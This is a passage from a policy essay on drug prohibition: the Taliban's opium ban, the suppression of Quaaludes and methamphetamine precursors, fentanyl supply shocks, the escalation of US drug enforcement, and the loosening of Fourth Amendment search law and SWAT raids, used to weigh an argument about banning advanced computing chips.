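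Heroin buyers abroad felt the ban much later than farmers did, because traffickers could sell opium from earlier harvests. KabulNow (2026) reported in June a UNODC estimate that stocks could last until the end of the year. After three harvests of very low Afghan production, the *World Drug Report 2026* found early signs that heroin supplies in Europe were falling.

In 2026 the harvest rose sharply for the first time since the ban. The planted area grew more than fourfold, and better rain raised yields. Farmers hid plots in cereal fields or behind compound walls, and staggered their planting so that inspectors would not find everything at once. In Helmand, over 90 per cent of poppy fields were hidden, according to Afghan Paper. The authorities say they destroyed 22,000 hectares, more than in either of the two previous years, though that could be because there was more poppy to destroy.

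High prices gave farmers a strong reason to take the risk. A kilogram of dry opium sold for about $500 in 2026, compared with less than $100 before the ban. The harvest was a quarter the size of the 2022 crop but earned nearly 40 per cent as much. Farmers described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops (Bjelica, *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, 2026). UNODC also attributed the increase to poverty, but thought it too early to call it a resurgence (ABC News, *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation*, 2026). A Taliban spokesman rejected the findings (Pajhwok Afghan News, *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan*, 2026).

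### What replaced Afghan opium

Growers in other countries replaced only part of the opium lost in Afghanistan. Farmers in Myanmar planted 53,100 hectares of poppy in 2025, the most in ten years, according to World Border Congress' *Myanmar’s opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak*. But the increase in Myanmar's output since 2021 is only about a tenth of the fall in Afghan production between 2022 and 2025.

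Some production also moved just across the border. Bjelica drew on interviews with two Afghans who had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy. In two countries near Afghanistan that UNODC does not name, officials destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 in 2022. Afghan opium prices fell in 2025 even though the harvest had shrunk, which UNODC considers a sign that buyers were getting opium elsewhere.

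Synthetic drugs may matter more in the long run. The Taliban's directorate says that traffickers turned to methamphetamine after the ban, and that some opium and heroin users switched to methamphetamine and various pills. This is consistent with UNODC's data, which show that methamphetamine seizures in the region rose while prices fell. But UNODC could not establish whether Afghan laboratories were making more of the drug or smugglers were bringing it in, and higher seizures don't prove that former heroin users were buying it. In Europe, the concern is nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids.

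### How the Quaalude trade ended

Methaqualone was a sleeping pill, sold in the United States as Quaalude, that teenagers often took with alcohol. According to *the quaalude lesson*, a page from the American television documentary series Frontline, by 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked it second only to marijuana in use and estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of world production went to the illegal trade. Gene Haislip, then the DEA's third-ranking official, became curious about the quantities. He recalled in an interview for Frontline's *The Meth Epidemic* that officers had just seized about 7 tons in three or four weeks, as much as was legally produced in the United States in a year.

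The tablets were coming from Colombia, which did not produce methaqualone, so the counterfeiters had to be importing the powder. Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs* bases its account on Haislip's unpublished memoir. In August 1980 Haislip flew to the Colombian port of Barranquilla and asked customs officers to seize a shipment and its paperwork. About a month later they stopped four tons of powder that a Hamburg broker had bought from a Hungarian state company. Another seizure, of more than 750 kilograms, led to China.

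Hungary was the world's largest producer of the drug but did not use it. Haislip took the evidence to Budapest in January 1981, and within days the government agreed to stop production. China took longer to act. Its production had jumped from 4 tons in 1979 to 36 tons in 1980, and through 1981 its officials promised cooperation but did little. In March 1982 Haislip described China's role, which had been classified until then, in a memo to the DEA's press officer. The memo reached a well-known newspaper columnist, and the story soon spread. In October China announced restrictions on exports. Haislip also persuaded West Germany and Austria to close off their supplies.

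By 1984 Quaaludes had almost disappeared from the American market. That year Congress banned the prescription version, which only one company made. Much of this account depends on Haislip, who had an incentive to present it as a triumph, and overdose statistics from the period are unreliable. Doctors had also begun to prescribe other sleeping pills, but that would not have stopped Colombian counterfeiters from pressing tablets if they could still get the powder. The closure of the factories that made it was therefore probably the main cause of the decline.

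The success lasted in the United States, although illicit producers elsewhere kept making methaqualone, which people in South Africa smoke under the name Mandrax. It is unclear what American users took instead. Haislip suspected that some of the smugglers were also flying in cocaine, which would have given them another source of income.

### Methamphetamine and the exemption for medicines

Haislip expected the same method to work against methamphetamine. Its main ingredients, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, also came from a few large manufacturers. A law regulating the bulk chemicals took effect in 1989, but after lobbying by drug companies it exempted finished medicines, including cold and allergy pills. Haislip told Frontline that illicit ephedrine became almost as expensive as cocaine, and that deaths and injuries from methamphetamine fell.

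The improvement did not last. Mexican traffickers began to import ephedrine from other countries, and American officials struggled to find the source until March 1994, when customs officers in Dallas opened containers on a flight from Switzerland and found 3.4 tons of it bound for Mexico City. Investigators then traced shipments to Mexico totaling 70 tons, with India and the Czech Republic among the sources. When those governments cooperated, traffickers turned to ephedrine tablets, and later to pseudoephedrine tablets. The DEA proposed to regulate wholesale sellers of pseudoephedrine tablets in 1996, but Congress gave the industry a year to adjust, which also gave traffickers time to prepare. After that they bought tablets in Canada and, Haislip believed, powder from new suppliers in Asia.

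The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the effects of one of these disruptions in a study published in 2009. When the US government cut off important precursor suppliers in mid-1995, the price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions had nearly done so within eighteen. These results support Haislip's claim that cutting off precursors can quickly reduce harm, though they also show that the effects of a single disruption may be brief.

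### Fentanyl since 2019

Something similar happened with fentanyl. In 2019, China agreed to halt exports of the finished drug. Domino Theory reports that American street prices then surged and deaths declined for several months. But Chinese suppliers could still sell the precursors, and Mexican traffickers set up laboratories to turn them into fentanyl. Deaths rose again, to nearly 78,000 in the year to June 2023.

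Deaths then began to fall, and by September 2025 they were down by nearly half. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026), Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues suggest that a major supply disruption was responsible, possibly because the Chinese government had acted. They found that seizures and purity had declined, and that Reddit posts about shortages had risen by 1,400 per cent within months. Deaths also fell in Canada, where drug policy is very different but traffickers depend on the same Chinese precursors.

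This evidence points to a real shortage, but how much of the fall in deaths it caused is uncertain. Deaths began falling in mid-2023, but the Reddit posts did not surge until that autumn. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions other possible explanations, including services that make drug use safer and the earlier deaths of many of the people at highest risk. Many of the people at highest risk in Canada could have died earlier too.

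If precursors were the cause, this disruption has already outlasted those of 1995 and 2019. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), a study of the fentanyl supply chain, finds that precursor suppliers are few and concentrated, which would help explain how pressure on China could have had such a large effect. It also finds high-risk suppliers in India, so traffickers may be able to buy precursors there instead.

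### Closing a bottleneck or coercing a population

These cases suggest two ways to suppress a drug's supply. Governments can cut off production at a bottleneck, such as the few factories that made methaqualone powder, or a state can coerce everyone who might produce the drug, as the Taliban did with Afghan farmers.

A drug's supply can be hard to cut off even when it has few makers. Methaqualone and the ingredients of methamphetamine both came from a small number of factories, but methaqualone was much easier to give up. Hungary made it but did not use it, and American doctors had other sleeping pills to prescribe. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine went into medicines that millions of people bought legally, so governments could not simply close the factories, and every exemption gave traffickers a possible source. With fentanyl, stopping the finished product achieved little while its ingredients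 remained on sale.

Closing a bottleneck also requires the cooperation of every government with an important factory. Haislip obtained it mainly by showing governments evidence and embarrassing them, without sending police into anyone's home. If China had refused, Colombian counterfeiters could have kept buying its powder regardless of what Hungary did. An ephedrine supplier in a country with weak controls could undo months of work elsewhere.

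Coercing a population does not require such a bottleneck, and in Afghanistan it produced by far the largest fall in output of these cases. But the Taliban had to reimpose the ban every planting season. The ban had made farmers poorer, and they could get several times the old price for their crop by breaking it. The Taliban also had no power over growers in Pakistan or Myanmar. Most governments could not treat their own farmers this way for long, and even under the Taliban the crop is now getting larger.

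The methaqualone case is the best evidence here against the claim that banning a profitable drug must lead to ever harsher enforcement. The suppliers stopped, so the DEA had little reason to seek wider powers against that trade. The number of chip factories is only part of the comparison with a computing ban, because advanced chips have far more legal buyers than methaqualone had. A rule that let most of those buyers keep their supply would face the problem that cold medicines posed for Haislip.

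## What escalation means and what drove it

Most drug markets, unlike the market for Quaaludes, continued to be supplied despite bans. The second step of the argument against a computing ban is that governments responded to this failure by escalating enforcement. Escalation means an increase in any of five things: the range of goods a ban covers, the severity of its penalties, the powers of officials, the money governments spend, and the force they use. The United States has a century of laws and statistics against which to test whether governments responded this way. Over that time, the five have often changed separately, sometimes in opposite directions.

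### A century of American drug laws

Drug bans in the United States began in cities and states. According to Stanford Law School's *The Drug War at 100* (2014), thirty-five states and territories had passed laws against opium before President Woodrow Wilson signed the Harrison Narcotics Act in December 1914. Congress wrote the new federal law as a tax, and it looked more like licensed control than prohibition. Importers, makers, pharmacists and doctors who handled opiates or cocaine had to register and pay the tax, and doctors could still prescribe the drugs in their professional practice. But the Treasury decided that this did not cover prescriptions that merely kept an addict supplied. The Supreme Court agreed in 1919 by five votes to four, which in effect turned the law into a ban for addicts.

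| Federal law | Drugs covered | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison Act, 1914 | Opiates and cocaine outside the registered medical trade | Up to 5 years |
| Marihuana Tax Act, 1937 | Cannabis | Up to 5 years |
| Boggs Act, 1951 | The same drugs | 2 to 5 years for a first offence, 10 to 20 for a third |
| Narcotic Control Act, 1956 | The same drugs | 5 to 20 years for a first sale, 10 to 40 for a later one; possible death sentence for selling heroin to a minor |
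| Controlled Substances Act, 1970 | Five schedules, including stimulants, sedatives and hallucinogens, which officials can extend | Almost no minimum sentences; up to 1 year for a first possession offence |
| Anti-Drug Abuse Act, 1986 | Close chemical relatives of listed drugs | At least 5 years for selling 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, 10 years for ten times as much |
| Anti-Drug Abuse Act, 1988 | Precursor chemicals | At least 5 years for possessing more than 5 grams of crack |
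| Fair Sentencing Act, 2010 | No change | Threshold for selling crack raised to 28 grams; no minimum for possessing it |
| HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025 | All fentanyl-related substances, as a class | Existing fentanyl minimums extended to the class |

Congress set minimum sentences in 1951 and raised them for the same drugs in 1956, which comes closest to the pattern that critics describe. In 1970 it dropped nearly all the minimums, after a Senate committee concluded that longer sentences had not reduced drug offences as expected. But the same Act made the list of banned drugs much easier to extend and allowed police to search some places without knocking. Congress brought back long minimum sentences in 1986, a few months after the basketball player Len Bias died from cocaine. Two years later it added to them and declared its aim to be a drug-free America by 1995.

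Penalties are still heavy despite later reforms. Six in ten people in federal prison for drug offences in 2018 were serving ten years or more, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Sentencing Decisions for Persons in Federal Prison for Drug Offenses, 2013–2018*. State laws are diverging. Twenty-four states have legalised cannabis for adults, but in June 2026 Louisiana's governor signed a law that makes possession a felony in some circumstances, as the legalisation campaign NORML reports in *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026).

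Officials' powers and the use of force grew mostly after 1970. In the 1980s Congress gave the armed forces a role in drug enforcement and let police keep more of the property they seized. More recently the federal government designated eight drug-trafficking cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. According to the White House's *National Drug Control Budget* (2025), the designation gives the government new legal powers to pursue the groups' suppliers and financiers.

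### Spending, arrests and prisoners

Federal spending on drug control was about $1.5 billion in 1981, nearly $10 billion in 1990 and about $18 billion in 2000. It is now about $44 billion across 19 agencies, according to the Office of National Drug Control Policy's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026). Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly eight times the 1981 figure.

These totals are an imperfect measure of enforcement. The Office, which Congress created in 1988 to coordinate drug policy, has changed which programmes it counts, and the budget includes treatment through Medicaid and veterans' hospitals. Budget requests for fiscal 2026 are a better guide to enforcement: $4.6 billion for Customs and Border Protection, $4.1 billion for federal prisons and $3.1 billion for the DEA. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security together asked for $16.3 billion.

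Arrests and imprisonment followed a different course from spending. The arrest figures below come from Drug Policy Facts' *US Arrests As Estimated By FBI UCR Program*. The prisoner figures come from its *Number Of Sentenced People In Federal Prison, by Most Serious Offense* up to 2022, and from Mueller and Kluckow's *Prisoners in 2023* (2025) for 2023.

| Year | Drug arrests | Violent-crime arrests | Federal prisoners serving drug sentences |
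|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 580,900 | 475,160 | 4,900 |
| 1990 | 1,089,500 | 705,500 | 30,470 |
| 2000 | 1,579,566 | 625,132 | 74,276 |
| 2006 | 1,889,810 | 611,523 | – |
| 2011 | 1,531,251 | 534,704 | 99,900 |
| 2019 | 1,558,862 | 495,871 | 73,210 |
| 2022 | 907,958 | 429,593 | 65,976 |
| 2023 | 870,874 | 443,790 | 64,649 |

Drug arrests more than tripled between 1980 and 2006, while the population grew by about a third. They have since fallen by more than half, to 831,446 in 2024, according to NORML's *Marijuana Possession Arrests Comprised Over 20% of All Drug-Related Arrests in 2024* (2025). Filter's *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests* warns of glaring inconsistencies in the FBI's 2024 numbers, so the decline is more reliable than the exact total.

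The rise was also uneven. Yearly figures from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2021) show a peak of 1.36 million drug arrests in 1989. Arrests then fell by a quarter in two years, just after Congress passed the 1988 Act, and did not exceed the 1989 peak until 1995.

The mix of drugs behind the arrests also changed. In 1980 marijuana accounted for 69 per cent of drug arrests. Over the next ten years marijuana arrests fell, while arrests for all other drugs more than quadrupled, from about 179,000 to 763,000. Between 1990 and 2006 the growth came mainly from marijuana, with arrests for possession alone making up 60 per cent of the increase.

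The number of people in state prisons for drug offences fell from 176,300 at the end of 2018 to 131,300 at the end of 2022. Prison counts leave out local jails, where most inmates are awaiting trial. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026) includes jails and gives a total of 362,000 people.

Imprisonment can also fall while drug arrests stay high. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug Arrests Stayed High Even as Imprisonment Fell From 2009 to 2019* (2022) found that police made more than a million arrests a year for drug possession throughout that decade, even though arrests of all kinds fell by 29 per cent. Over the same period, the number of people in state prisons for drug offences fell by about a third. Escalation therefore appears to have reversed in those years if it is measured by prison numbers, but not if it is measured by possession arrests.

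### Why failure might lead to more enforcement

If legislators judge an agency by its seizures and arrests, almost any result can justify a larger budget. They can take high seizures as evidence that the spending is effective, and low seizures as evidence that traffickers are evading enforcement. If the drug stays on sale, they are likely to infer that there are too few officers, because the counts don't show that sellers have replaced what they lost.

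The growth in marijuana arrests after 1990 fits this account, since possession arrests are plentiful and need little investigation. But more marijuana use, or a policy of stopping more people for minor offences, would have produced the same figures. Federal officials also set targets that they cannot meet with arrests. The White House's budget document for 2026 lists fewer overdose deaths and less drug use among young people as objectives.

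The theory of interventionism offers an explanation for escalation that does not depend on bad statistics. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that when a government intervenes in a market, buyers and sellers adapt, often in ways that officials dislike. Officials must then either withdraw the measure or add another. Redford and Powell applied this theory to drugs in *Dynamics of Intervention in the War on Drugs* (2016). They trace the Harrison Act to problems that earlier state and federal drug laws had created, and they argue that the Act's own unintended consequences prompted further laws.

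The pursuit of methamphetamine's ingredients, from ephedrine powder to cold tablets, is a good later example. Officials aimed each new rule at the product that traffickers had just adopted, which is stronger evidence of cause than the order of events alone. The bans on chemical relatives of listed drugs in 1986 and on fentanyl-related substances in 2025 have a similar explanation, since chemists can alter a molecule faster than officials can list the new version.

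Interventionism therefore explains well why bans cover more and more goods. It explains rising penalties less well, because a new drug or supplier does not require a longer sentence for selling an old drug. The laws of 1951 and 1956 raised penalties for drugs that were already illegal. The theory is also hard to refute, since it fits a government that repeals a failed measure as well as one that expands it. Redford and Powell's evidence stops at 1914, when federal drug enforcement had hardly begun.

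Even the Harrison Act has competing explanations. White's *The Making of American Drug Policy* offers three: Congress wanted better relations with China, doctors and pharmacists wanted to protect their incomes, or a few determined reformers pushed the law through. *Segment from All Hopped Up*, from the American history programme BackStory, describes the Act as a way to save face, because American diplomats were urging other governments to suppress opium while their own country had almost no federal law against it. These explanations are compatible with Redford and Powell's, because earlier laws could have created the problem and diplomacy could have decided when Congress acted. But if diplomacy was the main reason, Congress might have passed the Act even without any enforcement failure.

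Agencies also have an interest in a larger ban. Harry Anslinger, who ran the Federal Bureau of Narcotics from 1930 to 1962, claimed that marijuana drove its users to uncontrollable rage and violent crime. Econlib's *From Harrison to Volstead* points out that no valid scientific study supported this claim, but the 1937 Act gave Anslinger's bureau another drug to police. This suggests a motive but does not show that the bureau's lobbying decided the vote, and the bureau still had only a few hundred agents decades later.

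Agencies always want money, so bureaucratic interest better explains why enforcement persists than why it grows at one time and shrinks at another. Powell observes in *The Economics Behind the U.S. Government's Unwinnable War on Drugs* that the Obama administration rejected the language of a drug war while enforcement budgets stayed large. The prison population still fell in those years, so agencies' interests could slow a reversal without preventing it.

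Politicians can also win votes by being tough on drugs. Congress passed both Anti-Drug Abuse Acts in the weeks before national elections, with large majorities from both parties. The timing alone is weak evidence of an electoral motive, because Congress often finishes major bills in October of an election year. The choice of long sentences is stronger evidence, because legislators could announce them at once and leave the costs to later budgets. A frightening new drug or one famous death may be enough to make politicians want to look tough, even if the previous policy has not failed.

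### Crime, race and punishment

Some of the growth in drug enforcement may have had little to do with drug prohibition. Violent crime per head rose more than fourfold between 1960 and 1991, and voters who feared crime might have supported harsher laws of every kind. This explanation fits the 1980s best, when arrests for violent crime rose by 48 per cent and drug arrests by 88 per cent.

Rising crime explains drug policy poorly in other periods. Congress passed the severe 1956 law when the murder rate was 4.1 per 100,000 people. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), that rate, shared with 1955 and 2025, is the lowest since its estimates began in 1936. Congress then relaxed penalties in 1970, when crime was climbing. Between 1995 and 2006, arrests for violent crime fell by 23 per cent, while drug arrests rose by 28 per cent.

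Fear of crime can outlast crime itself, so a delayed effect remains possible. Sawyer and colleagues argue that false claims by opponents of reform now shape public perceptions of crime more than data or first-hand experience do. Crime is also hard to treat as a separate cause, because part of the violence that frightened voters in the 1980s came from cocaine dealers fighting over territory in the banned trade. To that extent, rising crime was one way prohibition led to more enforcement.

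Racial politics influenced American drug laws from the start. *The Drug War against Civil Liberty and Human Rights* describes how San Francisco banned opium smoking in dens at a time when American workers resented Chinese labourers for accepting low wages. Americans could still buy medicines that contained opium, so the drug's effects alone can't easily explain why the city targeted smoking, which people associated with the Chinese.

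A century later, the 1986 Act required the same sentence for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. In 2018, more than half of the men serving federal drug sentences of at least twenty years were Black, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. These unequal results do not prove that legislators intended them, and some Black members of Congress, including Charles Rangel of Harlem, supported the Act because crack was doing great damage in their districts.

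Race probably explains which drugs and which people the laws hit hardest better than it explains the total amount of enforcement. Pew found that drug arrests of Black people fell by 37 per cent between 2009 and 2019, more than three times the fall among white people. Yet possession arrests overall held steady, partly because police arrested more white people for methamphetamine. If racial hostility had been the main thing sustaining possession arrests, they should have fallen as the disparity narrowed.

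The United States also became more punitive in general. By Sawyer and colleagues' count, four out of five people in its prisons and jails are there for something other than a drug offence. The whole prison population about quadrupled between 1980 and 2000, while the number of people in state and federal prisons for drug offences rose thirteen- to fourteenfold, from about 24,000 to about 325,000, by the Bureau of Justice Statistics' counts. Roughly, then, the general increase accounts for a fourfold rise in drug prisoners, and the remaining factor of a little over three was specific to drugs. Drug offences also rose as a share of all arrests, from 5.6 per cent in 1980 to 13.1 per cent in 2006.

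This calculation shows that general punitiveness cannot account for the whole increase. It does not identify the other causes, which could include the spread of cocaine, longer drug sentences, more policing of drug users and the political motives already described.

### When failure led to retreat

A better test of the claim about failure is to look for bans that failed without enforcement growing. Alcohol prohibition, which began in 1920, is the best known. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first sale of alcohol from six months to five years, but national prohibition was over by the end of 1933. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes the drug war, attributes repeal to the ban's failures, including crime and corruption. The Depression mattered too, because governments wanted the tax revenue and the jobs. Drinkers were also a large part of the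 electorate, unlike heroin users.

The 1970 Act is a smaller example of the same thing, since Congress cut sentences because it thought they had not worked. The fentanyl epidemic is another example. Supply control was failing badly in the years up to 2023, as deaths from the drug climbed, but drug arrests fell by 44 per cent between 2019 and 2023, and federal drug imprisonment also fell. The pandemic explains part of the drop in arrests, which began in 2020, but not why they had still not recovered by 2024. The law did, however, expand to ban all fentanyl-related substances.

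Failure has thus led fairly regularly to bans on more substances, because suppliers' adaptations leave officials with a specific gap to close. It has led much less consistently to longer sentences and more arrests. Sentence lengths and arrest numbers have risen after some failures and fallen after others, and the order of events alone does not show why.

Differences between US states suggest the same. Pew compared states' drug imprisonment rates with their rates of drug use, drug arrests and overdose deaths in a 2018 study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drugs and Prisons, Jails, Probation, and Parole*. It found no statistically significant relationship, even after allowing for income, education, unemployment and race. Tennessee imprisoned drug offenders at more than three times New Jersey's rate, although residents of the two states reported almost the same level of drug use.

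Pew compared states to learn whether prison deters drug use, but the comparison also bears on what drives enforcement. If worse drug problems led states to punish more, the states with the worst problems should have had the most prisoners, and Pew found no such pattern. This isn't decisive, because a bad drug problem might fill a state's prisons, and full prisons might then reduce the problem, hiding the link. Pollack and Reuter's finding that tougher enforcement has little visible effect on drug prices makes that less likely. The number of drug offenders a state imprisons probably depends largely on its own laws, prosecutors and politics.

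## Searches, raids and telephone records

The third step of the argument is that drug enforcement restricted people's liberties, including those of people who never used drugs. In the United States, much of this loss of liberty comes from how police have to investigate drug sales. A burglary victim calls the police, lists what is missing and may later testify, but nobody reports a drug sale, because the buyer and the seller both got what they wanted and both could go to prison. Police therefore have to find drug sales themselves by paying informants, buying drugs undercover, searching people who look suspicious and listening to telephone calls.

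These methods often affect people who have broken no law. An informant may invent a story to get a shorter sentence, an officer may stop the wrong car, and a wiretap also picks up calls from the suspect's relatives. Burglary detectives make mistakes too, but they start with a known crime, which limits whom they have reason to search.

Other bans on dealings between willing parties led police to the same methods. In two bootlegging cases during alcohol prohibition, the Supreme Court let officers search cars without a warrant (Carroll v. United States, 1925) and tap telephones without one (Olmstead v. United States, 1928). Katz v. United States (1967), in which the Court reversed its position on electronic eavesdropping, involved a gambler who had placed illegal bets from a telephone booth. These cases suggest that the lack of a complainant, rather than anything peculiar to drugs, leads police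 to use intrusive methods. It is not the only cause, since neighbours do complain about open street dealing, and drugs are small and easy to destroy, which gives police a separate reason to search without warning.

### How the Supreme Court adapted search law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence. Courts often exclude illegally obtained evidence, so most disputes about searches reach judges when defendants challenge evidence that police found. People rarely sue over searches that found nothing. From the 1980s on, many of the leading cases involved drugs.

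In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a local couple, Lance and Sue Gates, of selling drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back loaded with drugs. Officers confirmed that he took such a flight and set off north by car the next morning. A judge issued a warrant, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. The Illinois courts threw out the evidence under a two-part test, because the police could not show how the writer knew this or why the writer should be trusted. In Illinois v. Gates (1983), the Supreme Court dropped that test and told judges to weigh all the circumstances together, which made anonymous tips much more useful to police.

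California v. Greenwood (1988) began with a tip that a man in Laguna Beach was dealing drugs. An investigator asked the rubbish collector for the bags the man had left at the kerb, found signs of drug use in them, and used that evidence to get a warrant to search his house. The Court held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in rubbish they leave out for collection, so police can search it without a warrant or any suspicion.

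Two later cases concerned traffic stops. In Whren v. United States (1996), plainclothes vice officers in Washington became suspicious of two young men whose truck had waited at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. When the truck turned without signalling and sped off, the officers stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine. The defendants argued that traffic enforcement was only a pretext, but the Court ruled unanimously that the officers' motive did not matter if they had seen a real traffic violation. Since nearly every driver breaks some traffic rule, police can stop almost anyone they follow for long enough.

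Illinois v. Caballes (2005) allowed police to use a drug dog during a traffic stop. A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for driving at 71 miles an hour in a 65 zone, and while he wrote a warning, a colleague walked a dog around the car. The dog reacted, and the troopers found marijuana. The Court held that the sniff did not invade any legitimate privacy because it could reveal only the presence of illegal drugs. Justice David Souter objected that dogs make mistakes. If 1 car in 100 carries drugs, and a dog reacts to 90% of those cars and 10% of the others, then among 1,000 cars it will react correctly to 9 and wrongly to 99. Police usually choose cars they already suspect, so the real proportion of errors should be lower, but each error can lead to the search of an innocent driver.

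The U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Acevedo* (1991) removed a limit on car searches. Police in Santa Ana watched Charles Acevedo leave an apartment that they knew contained marijuana, carrying a paper bag of about the right size. He put it in the trunk of his car and drove away, and they stopped him and opened the bag without a warrant. Under earlier decisions, officers with probable cause to search a whole car could open any container in it, but officers with probable cause to search only the container needed a warrant. The Court ended that warrant requirement. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that, under the ruling, a briefcase had more protection in its owner's hand on a public street than in a locked trunk.

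Stevens also counted 30 Fourth Amendment cases involving narcotics that the U.S. Supreme Court had heard since 1982. Of these, 28 involved a search or seizure without a valid warrant. The Court had upheld the search or seizure in 27 of the 30. Stevens concluded that the Court had become "a loyal foot soldier in the Executive's fight against crime".

The count shows that the justices intervened mainly to help the police, but it does not show how often American courts approved drug searches. The justices choose which cases to hear, and in any field of law they reverse most of the decisions they review. In 29 of the 30 cases the government had brought the appeal, so the lower courts had usually ruled for the defendant. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that none of the recent rulings had changed the law dramatically, although each had favoured the police.

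Stevens doubted that the police needed looser search rules. Between 1980 and 1986 the number of federal defendants convicted in drug cases rose by 134 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for other crimes. District courts dismissed 22.2 per cent of drug cases in 1980 and 13.8 per cent in 1989. These figures suggest that the old rules had not badly hampered police, though the looser rules of those years may have contributed to prosecutors' success.

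Stewart (1989), in *Supreme Court Report*, dated the erosion of Fourth Amendment protection to 1984, when the Court, in another drug case, began to admit evidence from defective warrants if officers had relied on them in good faith. Stewart considered the 1989 drug-testing decisions further erosion. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n* (1989), the majority approved a federal rule that required blood and urine tests of railway workers after major accidents, including workers whom nobody suspected of anything.

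Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. *Thurgood Marshall's Prescient Warning* (2013) reprints a condensed version of his opinion. Marshall accepted that the country had to act against drugs but thought this made vigilance more necessary, because "grave threats to liberty often come in times of urgency". Only Justice William Brennan joined him. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Uphold Drug Tests for Rail, Customs Workers* reported that two more justices dissented in a companion case about testing customs officers. One of them, Antonin Scalia, had voted for the railway tests. He saw evidence that drunk or drugged crews had caused train crashes but none that customs officers had a drug problem, and only five of the 3,600 employees tested had tested positive.

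The Court has also ruled against the police in drug cases. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court held that this was a search and required a warrant. It reached the same result in Florida v. Jardines (2013), where officers took a drug dog to a suspect's front door. In Rodriguez v. United States (2015), a Nebraska officer kept a driver waiting seven or eight minutes for a dog sniff after writing a traffic warning. The Court ruled that police cannot prolong a stop in this way without reasonable suspicion of another crime.

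Kyllo and Jardines were both five-to-four decisions, and both concerned the home, which the Fourth Amendment has always protected most strongly. Rodriguez left Caballes in force for dogs that arrive before the officer finishes the ticket. The drug cases thus weakened privacy mainly in cars, in rubbish and at work, and came within one vote of weakening it in the home as well.

### Raids

A suspect can flush cocaine down a toilet while police wait at the door. Police traditionally had to knock and announce themselves before forcing entry, but the federal drug law of 1970 let them seek warrants that waived this requirement. Congress repealed that provision in 1974, after federal agents had burst into the wrong homes in Collinsville, Illinois. Surprise raids continued because states had their own rules and courts allowed exceptions. In Richards v. Wisconsin (1997), the Supreme Court unanimously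 refused to exempt all serious drug cases from the knocking rule, but it let officers enter without knocking if they reasonably suspected that knocking would be dangerous or let suspects destroy evidence.

Police increasingly used SWAT teams, squads with military-style weapons and training, for drug raids. In a survey published by Peter Kraska and Victor Kappeler in 1997, police departments in American cities of at least 50,000 people reported about 3,000 SWAT deployments in 1980 and 30,000 in 1995. Drug arrests rose only to about two and a half times their 1980 level over the same period. Roughly three-quarters of the 1995 deployments were to serve warrants, mostly in drug cases, while less than a fifth were for hostage-takings or barricaded suspects.

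The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found a similar pattern in more than 800 deployments by 20 agencies, most of them in 2011 and 2012. According to its 2014 report, *War Comes Home*, 79 per cent of the deployments were to search a home, and 62 per cent were to search for drugs. Only 7 per cent involved a hostage, a barricaded suspect or an active shooter. In at least 36 per cent of the drug searches, the team found no contraband. The ACLU campaigns against such raids, and its sample included only agencies that had handed over usable records, so these percentages may not hold nationally. But Kraska and Kappeler had reached much the same conclusion from a broad survey, so the ACLU's result is unlikely to have come entirely from its choice of agencies.

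Maryland collected better data because of a mistaken raid. In July 2008 a SWAT team broke into the home of Cheye Calvo, mayor of the small town of Berwyn Heights, and shot his two dogs. Traffickers had been sending marijuana to the addresses of people who knew nothing about it, including his, and intercepting the parcels on arrival. The state then required every police agency to report its SWAT deployments for several years.

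Jonathan Mummolo, a political scientist, used those reports in a study published in 2018. About nine in ten SWAT deployments in Maryland were to serve search warrants. Neighbourhoods with larger Black populations had more of them, even after Mummolo allowed for local crime rates. Mummolo also used national data on about 9,000 agencies to compare changes in crime and injuries to officers between agencies that acquired a SWAT team and agencies that did not. Acquiring a team did not detectably reduce violent crime or the number of officers killed or assaulted. In a separate experiment, people who saw a photograph of heavily armed police became less willing to support police funding.

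Mummolo's national comparison measured whether an agency had a SWAT team, not how often it raided homes, and it could have missed a small benefit. But if surprise raids made drug policing much safer, the figures should have shown some improvement. Some cities have since restricted such raids. Louisville, Kentucky, banned no-knock warrants in June 2020, three months after officers with a no-knock warrant killed Breonna Taylor in her home during a drug investigation. The officers said they had knocked anyway.

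### Wiretaps

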